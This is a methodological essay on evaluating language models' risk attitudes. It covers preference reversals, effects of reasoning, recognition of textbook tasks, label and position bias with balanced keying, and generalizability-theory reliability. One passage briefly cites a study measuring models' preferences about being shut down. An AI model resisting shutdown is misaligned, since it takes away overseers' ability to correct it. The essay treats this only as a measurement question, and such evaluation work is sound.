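The evaluator can ask the model to choose between two gambles or to price each one. The two methods should rank the gambles the same way, but in the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one while asking a higher price for the second, a pattern called preference reversal. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $30, but demand more money to give up the 30% chance. Both gambles have an expected payoff of $9.

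A preregistered experiment found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 such pairs, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. For each pair, each model was asked in separate conversations to choose a gamble, to price the safer one and to price the riskier one. Each question was repeated ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

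Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and q the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, counting ties as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Even the most favorable pairing of choices with prices would leave a disagreement of |c − q|, or 0.45 here. The averages for the main prompt format were:

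| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

These reversals were about four times as common in one direction as in the other, whereas random answers would split evenly between the two. Random answering therefore does not explain the total inconsistency rate of 48.4%, even though it would produce a similar rate of 50%. Inconsistency was also low on the pairs with a clearly better gamble, so the models were able to compare gambles in general.

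The response format therefore partly determines the result. An evaluator would often call these models cautious after counting their choices, but risk-seeking after comparing their prices. A common explanation for this pattern in people is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. The experiment doesn't show whether this also happens in models, which may instead have learned the pattern from published examples. Neither format is the correct one, so it makes sense to use the one closest to the model's intended job. A model that will recommend investments should be tested with choices, one that will set bids should be tested with prices, and one that will do both should be tested with both.

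### Reasoning and realism

Reasoning before answering reduced the reversals in all four models, but it also changed their measured risk aversion. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning first, two became less risk-averse and two became more so. Gemma 2 (9B) went from the second least risk-averse of the four to the most risk-averse. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing the higher expected payoff, while asking for a longer mathematical one often moved them partway back. It makes sense to test a model with the same opportunity to reason that it will have in use. An answer without reasoning is relevant to a system that replies at once, but is weak evidence about an agent that plans before it acts.

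Realism involves a similar tradeoff. Abstract gambles have known odds, so the evaluator can calculate what a risk-neutral chooser would do, but they look like textbook exercises. A realistic scenario, such as whether to run an untested script, is closer to the decision that matters. But if it doesn't state the odds, a model may refuse either because it assigns a high probability to failure or because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, and the evaluator can't tell which. A useful compromise is to state the probabilities and payoffs in a realistic scenario and also present the same numbers as an abstract gamble, so that any difference in the model's choices is due to the setting.

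### When the model only calculates expected payoffs

A simple count of risky choices can make a risk-neutral model look cautious or reckless. If the riskier option has the higher expected payoff in 70% of the questions, a risk-neutral model will choose the riskier option 70% of the time, so its score reflects how the evaluator wrote the questions.

Even a perfectly consistent answer can be hard to interpret, as the bomb risk game shows. The player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns one unit for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Opening k boxes earns k(100 − k)/100 units on average, which is highest at 50. In the experiments of Wang, Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek consistently opened 50 boxes, but it also consistently contributed half of its money in a game about sharing. Its choice of 50 may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "half" rather than a correct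 calculation.

Gambles with equal expected payoffs avoid this problem. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) includes lottery questions with equal expected payoffs and others with unequal ones. In one example, option A pays $100 or $200 with equal chances, and option B pays $120 with a 60% chance and $140 otherwise. A has the wider spread but also the higher expected payoff, $150 against $128, so a model may choose A only because it pays more on average. Adding $22 to both of B's payoffs makes the expected payoffs equal, and the choice then depends on the spread.

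A model that chooses only by expected payoff has no basis for choosing between two options with the same expected payoff, so its answer may depend on something else, such as which option comes first. The evaluator should therefore present each pair in both orders. It also helps to include pairs in which the riskier option pays slightly more or slightly less on average, as the Holt-Laury list does, because these show how much expected payoff the model will give up to avoid or take a risk.

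### When the model recognizes the task

Many risk tasks appear in textbooks and papers along with the typical human answers. A model may reproduce these answers because it learned them in training.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic questions to 12 models from four families. In one question, people who have received $1,000 usually prefer another $500 for certain to a 50% chance of another $1,000. When they have received $2,000 instead, most prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to losing $500 for certain. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, and the older Claude 2 did so on one. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, larger and newer models were more often correct.

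Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like. Another possible explanation is that larger models have memorized more of the literature. But the larger models also invested more like people in a task based on stock charts from a 2022 study, which is less famous than the classic questions, and this counts against memory as the whole explanation. The models Bini and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Ge and colleagues altered the classic gambles to make recognition less likely, and found that newer models did not choose much like people.

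The best test of recognition is to change a famous task and see whether the model's answers change sensibly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, but people typically offer only a small amount to play.

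At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of 28 models also named a finite price, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues call this outcome-level resemblance, meaning that the answer looks human. Mechanism-level alignment would require the answers to change as people's do when the game changes. When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, its expected payoff became $21 and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount, so the typical bid roughly doubled even though the game was worth less.

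Other changes gave similar results. When offered 100 plays and a budget of $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid $100 per play, the most they could afford. Telling models to imagine being human did not change their response pattern in 73 of 112 cases. Huang and colleagues took their expectations about people from earlier research and didn't test people on the same prompts, so the comparison with humans is approximate. But the jump from $10 to $21 doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that a low bid in the original game is poor evidence of caution.

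For a price list, the simplest change is to multiply every payoff by the same number. Tripling the Holt-Laury payoffs gives $6.00 or $4.80 for option A and $11.55 or $0.30 for option B. Under Holt and Laury's utility function, tripling the payoffs shouldn't change any choice, so a large change in the number of safe choices suggests that the model relied on the familiar numbers. A new cover story is a weaker test, because a model could reasonably take different risks with a patient's health than with casino chips. Using several cover stories about money reduces this problem.

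### When the model misunderstands the rules

A model may also look reckless because it misread the rules, which a comprehension question can catch. For the card task, the evaluator could ask for the score of a round with several gain cards and then a loss card. Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend such questions especially for complex tasks. It is better to ask them in a separate conversation, since working through the payoffs could change how the model plays.

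Another check is to include dominance items, in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one, so attitude to risk shouldn't affect the choice. The last row of the Holt-Laury list is an example. The seven open models that Buchanan and Foster tested chose the better portfolio in all 1,260 such comparisons. A model that fails these items should not get a risk score, but passing them only shows that the model can recognize an obvious advantage.

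It is also worth checking whether the model responds to the odds. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player guesses which color of box hides a token and bets some of their points on the guess. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that people bet more as their odds improved, whereas DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90% of their points at all odds. These models may have ignored the odds, or they may have been maximizing their expected points. If the chance of winning is p, each point bet earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a risk-neutral player bets as much as possible whenever p is above one half. Evaluators could distinguish the two explanations by adding rounds in which they assign the player the less likely color. In those rounds, a player who understands the odds and cares only about expected payoff would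 bet as little as possible.

### Fitting a utility function

After these checks, an evaluator may want to summarize many choices with a utility function, as Holt and Laury did with r. The summary is only useful if the function predicts the model's choices. Wang, Li and Chen tested this by fitting a wide range of utility functions to six models' choices between random lotteries. They assumed that the chance of choosing the riskier option R over the safer option S is

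P(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(R) − U(S))))

where U is the expected utility of an option and b is how strongly the model responds to differences in utility. They then used the best function for each model to predict choices that they had left out of the fitting.

| Model | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pre-trained | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pre-trained | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
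| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | trained for mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | trained for reasoning | 60.1% |

The functions fitted the instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, better than the pre-trained models, which have only learned to predict text. Wang, Li and Chen also conclude that models aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fit poorly. But the remaining models are a mathematics model and a reasoning model, so the poor fit may have more to do with reasoning than with human feedback. Random guessing would predict half of the choices, so predicting 60% of them is not enough to support any description of a model's attitude to risk. A 13-question risk questionnaire did not reveal this problem, because it rated all six models as average.

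Ge and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their four-parameter function fitted the choices of reasoning models, including a version of the same Qwen mathematics model, almost perfectly when the prompt stated the odds. The choice of questions may explain the difference. If a model follows expected payoffs, a utility function can predict its choices well when those payoffs differ, but not when they are equal. Wang, Li and Chen included pairs of options with equal expected payoffs.

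Buchanan and Foster's results also show how much the choice of questions affects their formula's fit. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the open models' logit gaps on portfolio pairs they selected to be most informative about β, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected pairs.

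## Separating risk preference from a habit of picking one option

A model that tends to answer "B" will look risk-seeking if B is always the gamble and cautious if B is always the sure payment. Balanced keying corrects for this by giving the risky answer each label or position equally often. Meyer and colleagues used this idea to argue that most of the apparent differences between language models on psychological tests come from response bias, a tendency to pick one label, position or end of a scale whatever the item says.

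### Letters, positions and agreement

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested for such habits by randomizing the letter and position of each answer choice in a set of survey questions. On most questions, both significantly affected the answers of models of every size. Many models favored A, perhaps because "A" often begins an English sentence. When "I" was available as a label, small models favored it instead, which supports that explanation. Using letters that are about equally common in English weakened the label effect somewhat, but models then relied more on position.

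*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label any option in the list, changed the models' bias toward particular options very little. Removing the letters reduced it notably, so they were a main cause. The remaining effect of position was irregular and depended on the model and the task.

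Questionnaires have a similar problem. If someone agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", their answers don't show how much they worry. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. Psychologists call this habit acquiescence, but models don't always lean toward yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which models leaned toward "No" in English, and reports that current models, including reasoning models, can still be extremely biased toward one of the two answers.

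### Estimating the preference and the habit

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer x with this model:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where a high answer indicates less. For a lottery, an evaluator can score a choice of B as 1 and a choice of A as 0, which makes m 0.5. The lottery is forward-keyed if B is the risky option and reverse-keyed if A is.

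Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R their average answer to the reverse-keyed items. Apart from noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so it is possible to solve for both:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model picks B in 80% of the lotteries where B is risky and in 60% of the lotteries where A is risky.

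| Lotteries | Chose B | Chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| B is risky | 80% | 80% |
| A is risky | 60% | 40% |
| Both sets together | 70% | 60% |

The balanced risk score is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.60, and the bias toward B is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 − 0.5 = 0.20. An evaluator who used only the lotteries where B is risky would report 0.80, and one who used only the others would report 0.40. If the options had equal expected payoffs, the first evaluator would conclude that the model is risk-seeking and the second that it is risk-averse.

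These formulas apply to a single model. To find out why models differ from each other, Meyer and colleagues computed the correlation ρ between F and R across models. If the models differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. When trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, and their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. It follows that

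bias share = bias variance / (trait variance + bias variance) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 gives a bias share of zero, and a correlation of 0 gives one half.

### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The 56 models answered each item in a new conversation, and the comparison sample was 20,993 people.

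For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models, so the bias shares were 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% between models. Five models each answered every item with the same number, but excluding them lowered the models' correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies bias shares above three quarters.

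Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the results. Neither can a tendency to give flattering answers, because it would lead a model to agree that it stays calm and deny that it worries, and the formulas would count that pattern as a trait.

Larger open models were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and bias was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. Their median bias matched that of people for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that of people for openness and extraversion.

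The study also used 24 instruments from the Basel-Berlin battery, on which tasks and questionnaires agree poorly even in people. For each instrument with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues compared the scores from the two kinds. Their index of average bias was 0.51 for risk instruments and 0.30 for personality instruments. It was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The index for the average human respondent was only 0.09, but this understates individual people's bias because Meyer and colleagues averaged everyone's answers before computing it, so one person's habit of agreeing could cancel another's habit of disagreeing.

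### Why balanced keying lowers internal consistency

Response bias can make a test look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which are good values by the usual standards. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one behavioral task. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

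A negative alpha may look like a mistake, but the response model predicts it. Before computing alpha, the evaluator reverses the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so a model's bias then raises half of its scores and lowers the other half. For a balanced test with k items, the average covariance between two items is

trait variance − bias variance/(k − 1)

On a test where all items have the same keying, the covariance between any two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance. For example, a ten-item test might be given to models that don't differ in the trait, with a variance of 1 each for bias and noise. With the models' habits unchanged, Cronbach's alpha is 0.91 if all ten items have the same keying and −1.11 if five are reverse-keyed.

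This pattern held in all ten versions of the procedure, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The versions varied in whether models saw earlier items, whether responses came from generated text or token probabilities, and whether the response scale was reversed. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, because all the items are still keyed in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it on only half of the items, which would take less work than writing new ones, but they did not test this.

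The correlation of −0.95 is less conclusive than it looks because instruments with different keying also differ in content. Of the 29 instruments, the 15 with no reverse-keyed items all come from the risk battery, while the five personality scales are all close to balanced. The personality questionnaire results are better evidence because they compare items about the same trait within one questionnaire.

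### Models can have the same preference

The bias share compares two sources of differences between models, so a preference that all models share doesn't affect it. A high bias share therefore doesn't show that models lack preferences. Suppose the true rates of risky choice in a group of models average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while their biases have a standard deviation of 0.15. The bias share is 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.02²), or 98%, yet every model clearly avoids risk. A balanced test with enough questions would give each model a score near 0.30, which would describe their common attitude well but be nearly useless for ranking them.

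Buchanan and Foster's results show that a model can have both a strong habit of picking one label and a definite attitude to risk. When they offered models a choice between two identical portfolios, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 (31B) put more than 99% of their probability on one label, on average, whereas Llama 3.1 (8B) was much closer to an even split. They also showed models each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped, and took half the difference between the two log-odds, the same correction as in the formula for θ. After this correction, all 12 models were risk-averse.

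The habit had the most influence on close decisions. The seven open models always chose the clearly better portfolio when there was one, but position decided 14% of the choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the choices between portfolios with equal value under the fitted utility function. Risk tests consist largely of such tradeoffs, so a model's score can still depend on the labels even if the model always chooses the clearly better option.

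*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that a model with no preference between two options may always answer "A" because the question doesn't let it express indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and utility functions then fit the choices of many models much better. This is a plausible explanation for the 42%, but it is less convincing for questionnaires, where an indifferent model could choose the midpoint instead of agreeing with opposite statements.

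Other studies also suggest that models differ little in their traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (*Personality Without Persons?*, 2026) gave an adapted Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. A comparison of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that tuning moved scores toward socially desirable traits, which would make models more alike.

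Most of the six models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* made consistent decisions and varied less than people did. At a given level of perceived risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision 99.7% of the time. However, the study scored every decision from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). If the options also appeared in that order, a habit of choosing one end of the scale would look as consistent as a risk preference.

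Models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and emotional intensity. They divided the variance in ratings into judgments that the models shared, each model's overall leaning, each model's responses to particular words, and noise. The responses to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. The same method would work with a large set of lotteries, although rating words is very different from choosing between gambles.

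### What temperature zero can hide

Meyer and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. This removes random variation, but it can also hide a risk preference that is weaker than the model's habit of picking one option.

Suppose a model's preference for the safe option adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, so the model would choose it 73% of the time if it had no label habit. Suppose also that a habit of picking A adds 3 to the log-odds of answering A. The log-odds of answering A are then 3 + 1 = 4 when the safe option is A and 3 − 1 = 2 when it is B. At temperature 0, the model answers A both times, so its balanced score is 0.5. At temperature 1, it chooses the safe option 98% of the time when that option is A and 12% of the time when it is B, for an average of 55%. Only half the difference in log-odds, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, recovers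 the original preference. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that averaging over a single swap of positions works only when the preference is strong enough relative to the position bias.

The trait estimates in Meyer and colleagues' study may therefore be too close to the midpoint and too similar to each other. The researchers doubt that random sampling would change the results much, and internal consistency also fell when they read the open models' token probabilities. This answers the concern well for the open models, but the proprietary models were tested only with generated text and were given the risk instruments without reasoning. The study also included only ten proprietary models, too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models.

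### Few tasks, and none cleanly balanced

The evidence on behavioral tasks is more limited than the evidence on questionnaires. The three tasks in Meyer and colleagues' main analysis were a price list and two sets of described lotteries. The researchers tested the balloon task, the card task and sampled lotteries only by feeding models the recorded choices of human participants and reading the probabilities the models assigned to the next choice, so the models didn't play these tasks themselves.

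The price list has no reverse-keyed items. One set of lotteries has both regular and reverse-keyed items, but which kind an item is depends on whether its gambles involve gains or losses. For example, B might be the risky option in every problem about gains and A the risky option in every problem about losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as people often do, would then answer A every time, and the formulas would treat this real preference as a habit of picking one label. The other set of lotteries was not quite the same test for models and people, because the models saw the options in a fixed order and people saw them in a random order.

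Meyer and colleagues conclude that using tasks doesn't avoid response bias. The warning is sensible, but their direct evidence for it comes only from these two sets of lotteries. The average bias of 0.51 for risk also comes from only nine of the 24 risk instruments, and seven of those nine are questionnaires about impulsivity or sensation seeking. The 81–90% figure is for personality and shouldn't be quoted as a result about risk.

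The response model also assumes that a language model's bias is the same for every item. This is contradicted by Buchanan and Foster's results, where Qwen 3 (8B) favored the first option in the portfolio pairs they had selected for their main estimates but the second option in a random sample of pairs. A bias estimated from one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another. Showing the same pair in both orders is safer than comparing different forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, because it only requires the bias to be the same for the two versions of that pair.

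### Order effects in newer models

Option order does not affect how some recent models choose between a simple gamble and a sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 game tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Changing which option came first made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it moved the estimate by 0.95 tokens, almost a tenth of the gamble's expected payoff.

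Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to the models' tendency to choose whichever option has the higher expected payoff. If so, removing the bias may leave few differences between these models to measure. The test used a single gamble with even odds, and the models may be less stable on harder problems.

These models ran with their default reasoning settings, which may have reduced their position bias, but reasoning doesn't always do so. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position effect became larger in all four and changed direction in one. Without an explanation, listing an option first influenced Llama 3.1 (8B) about as much as raising that option's expected return by 4.5 percentage points. With an explanation, the equivalent increase was about 14 points.

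### Balancing a test and reporting the result

The evaluator should present each pair of lotteries twice, swapping the contents of options A and B. This changes the riskier lottery's label and position together, so averaging the model's choices across the two versions balances both. To find out whether the model favors a letter or a position, the evaluator needs four versions, in which the riskier lottery is labeled A or B and comes first or second. On a price list, the evaluator can swap the safe and risky columns, while a questionnaire needs reverse-keyed items.

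A study should report the risk score, the bias, and the share of pairs in which the model picked the same letter before and after the swap. The last figure is needed because opposite habits can cancel out in the bias estimate. If a model picks A in both versions of 20% of the pairs, and B in both versions of another 20%, its estimated bias is zero even though position decided its choices in 40% of the pairs.

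*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a common measure of how unevenly a model uses the answer letters is the product of two quantities: the share of questions on which reordering changes the answer, and how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Park and Lee tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that the answer changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Dividing out a model's average preference for each letter made the use of letters more even but hardly reduced the number of changed answers, so this correction is not a substitute for presenting both orders.

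Scoring mistakes can undo a balanced design. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes an analysis that failed to reverse the models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items. The mistake roughly doubled the apparent difference between models and people on those items. The same analysis measured acquiescence with F − R instead of F + R, the sum that reveals this bias. F − R is zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and large for one who pays attention to the content.

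Before accepting a score, the evaluator should compute it separately for the lotteries where A is risky and the lotteries where B is risky. If one set gives 0.70 and the other 0.62, both support the same description, and the evaluator can report a risk score of 0.66 with a bias of 0.04. The model in the earlier example scored 0.80 and 0.40. If the lotteries had equal expected payoffs, the evaluator should not call it risk-seeking or risk-averse, because its balanced score of 0.60 is correct only if the bias works exactly as the formula assumes. Log-odds, if available, may show which description is right. A ranking of several models should also be the same in both sets. The evaluator should not include a test that can't be balanced in a composite index, because its bias would become part of the total.

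## Repeating the test across seeds, wordings and versions

A score from a balanced test may still change when an evaluator repeats the test. People usually retake a test on a later day, but an evaluator retesting a language model has to decide what to change. A score that stays stable under a new random seed may shift with a new wording or model version.

### What counts as a retest

| What the evaluator changes | What the comparison measures |
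|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in a model's output) | How much chance affects the score |
| Session, by starting a new conversation | How much earlier messages affect it |
| Wording, by paraphrasing the prompt | How much the exact phrasing affects it |
| Scenario, with the same payoffs and odds | How much the cover story affects it |
| Language | How much the language, or the particular translation, affects it |
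| Model version, under the same name | Whether the developer's changes have affected it |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses "test-retest reliability" to mean agreement between separate runs of one prompt with the same settings, and "parallel-forms reliability" to mean agreement between prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. A paper can therefore report high test-retest reliability after changing only the seed.

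At a temperature of zero, even that comparison provides almost no evidence about risk propensity, because 100 copies of a prompt should produce 100 identical answers, whatever the prompt measures. Small rounding differences in the computation or an unannounced update can still change an answer, so the workflow recommends retesting at temperature zero too, as a check on the software.

"Reliability" also has two uses in this field. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that studies of people usually assess consistency across a population, whereas studies of models often test whether one model stays consistent under small changes. A test on which all models score the same can be reliable only in the second sense.

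### Variance components in an invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives a group of models a price list with ten rows. Each call to a model covers the whole list, and the score is the share of rows in which the model takes the risky option. The spread in scores has three sources, with these invented variances:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model: lasting differences between models | 0.010 | 0.10, or one row |
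| Model-by-wording: a wording raises some models' scores more than others' | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Call: chance differences between calls with the same prompt | 0.040 | 0.20, or two rows |

Each of these is a variance component. The evaluator runs 100 calls per model on a single wording, which shrinks the error from chance to 0.040/100 = 0.0004. If that wording is the whole test, the way each model reacts to it is part of what the test measures, and

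reliability = (0.010 + 0.015) / (0.010 + 0.015 + 0.0004) = 0.98

If the evaluator wants to know how the models would compare on other wordings, the reaction to this particular wording is error, and

reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.015 + 0.0004) = 0.39

Both figures are correct, and they come from the same data. More calls would barely help with the second, which can't exceed 0.010/0.025 = 0.40 however many there are. Spreading the 100 calls over ten wordings does help, because it averages out the models' reactions to each one:

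reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.015/10 + 0.040/100) = 0.84

This approach is called generalizability theory, and Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972.

### How many wordings and how many calls

Let M, W and E be the variances for model, model-by-wording and call. With w wordings and n calls on each, the reliability for new wordings is M / (M + W/w + E/(wn)). Solving for w gives the number of wordings needed to reach a target reliability R:

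w = R/(1 − R) × (W + E/n) / M

For the invented variances, rounding up to whole wordings, the requirements are:

| Calls per wording | Wordings for 0.80 | Total calls per model | Wordings for 0.90 | Total calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 21 | 105 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 18 | 180 |

Making one call per wording keeps the total number of calls lowest, but someone has to write each wording and check that it keeps the same meaning. If that work costs as much as c calls, the total cost is lowest with √(c × E/W) calls per wording. With c = 20, this is √(20 × 0.040/0.015) ≈ 7, and the evaluator would need nine wordings to reach 0.80.

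The evaluator can estimate the variances from a pilot in which every model gets every wording, with at least two calls each. Analysis of variance gives three quantities called mean squares:

- The mean square for calls is the variance among calls that share a model and a wording.
- The mean square for model-by-wording starts from each model's average on each wording. It is n times the variance that remains after removing the models' overall averages and the wordings' overall averages.
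- The mean square for models is wn times the variance of the models' overall averages.

The estimates are then

E = calls

W = (model-by-wording − calls) / n

M = (models − model-by-wording) / (wn)

In the invented example with ten wordings and ten calls, the mean squares would be about 0.04, 0.19 and 1.19. These give W = 0.15/10 = 0.015 and M = 1.00/100 = 0.010. An estimate can be negative by chance, and researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero.

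The calculation assumes that the wordings in the pilot differ as much as the prompts the model will get in use. Ten near-copies of one sentence would make W look small, and the test would seem more reliable than it is.

### Why a shared wording effect matters for thresholds

Changing the wording can also raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. Suppose three models score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 on one wording, and a bolder wording adds 0.15 to each. The ranking stays the same, but if a company rejects any model that scores above 0.58, all three pass with the first wording and fail with the second.

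Generalizability theory distinguishes two kinds of error, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formulas for both. Relative error matters for ranking respondents and includes only effects that differ between them. Absolute error matters for comparing scores with a threshold and also includes effects that all respondents share.

If the shared wording effect in the invented example has a variance of 0.020, using ten wordings adds 0.020/10 = 0.002 to the error variance of absolute scores. The coefficient for rankings stays at 0.84, while the one for absolute scores is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0019 + 0.002) = 0.72. A team that has already chosen its model can use the size of the error instead of a coefficient. With ten wordings and ten calls each, a score is typically off by √0.0039 ≈ 0.06, or about half a row out of ten, compared with √0.0354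 ≈ 0.19, or almost two rows, for 100 calls on one wording.

The effect of wording that models share leaves their ranking unchanged only if every model gets the same wordings. If one laboratory tests its model with a cautious prompt and another uses a bold one, the measured difference between the models will partly reflect the difference between the prompts.

### Variance components in real evaluations

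*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied generalizability theory to models' preferences for themselves, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The study presented 15 outcomes to eight models in five prompt formats, with five repetitions. The main analysis covered only five of the models because it required a score in every cell. Its coefficient showed how consistent a model's ordering of the 15 outcomes would be in new formats.

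| Prompt formats | Repetitions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

Doubling the number of formats improved the result a good deal more than doubling the repetitions, which hardly helped. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Hung also simulated data in which the format had no effect on the models' preferences. The format usually accounted for less than 37% of the model-specific variance in these simulations, compared with 88% in the real data.

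These formats differed far more than paraphrases do. One asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked for a rate at which to trade them. Paraphrases of a single risk task should therefore agree better, but their agreement can mislead. Choosing between outcomes and predicting one's own choice gave almost the same ordering (a correlation of 0.99), but choosing had no positive correlation with a format that graded costs in words (−0.29). An evaluator who used only the first two formats would have been far too confident in that ordering.

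The coefficient can be almost useless when it is estimated from too few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work). The analysis included five models and gave a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Neither this study nor Hung's measured risk propensity, so their results can't replace a pilot with the evaluator's own task.

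### The best case for stability

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, make the best case that models have lasting attitudes to risk. They tested 50 models and described their risk preferences as "diverse and stable". The five tasks were:

- a direct question about whether the model is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- a rating of its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10
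- an investment of any part of $10 in a risky asset
- a choice among six gambles
- a division of $100 between a stock fund and government bonds.

They sent each prompt 100 times at the default settings and repeated the last three tasks with stakes 10 and 100 times as high. They also checked whether a model's answers to the direct question predicted its scores on the other four tasks. All the statistically significant relationships went in the expected direction. They did not paraphrase the risk tasks, translate them or retest the models after an update.

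To see whether higher stakes changed the order of the models, Ouyang and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the new ranking the original ranking explained:

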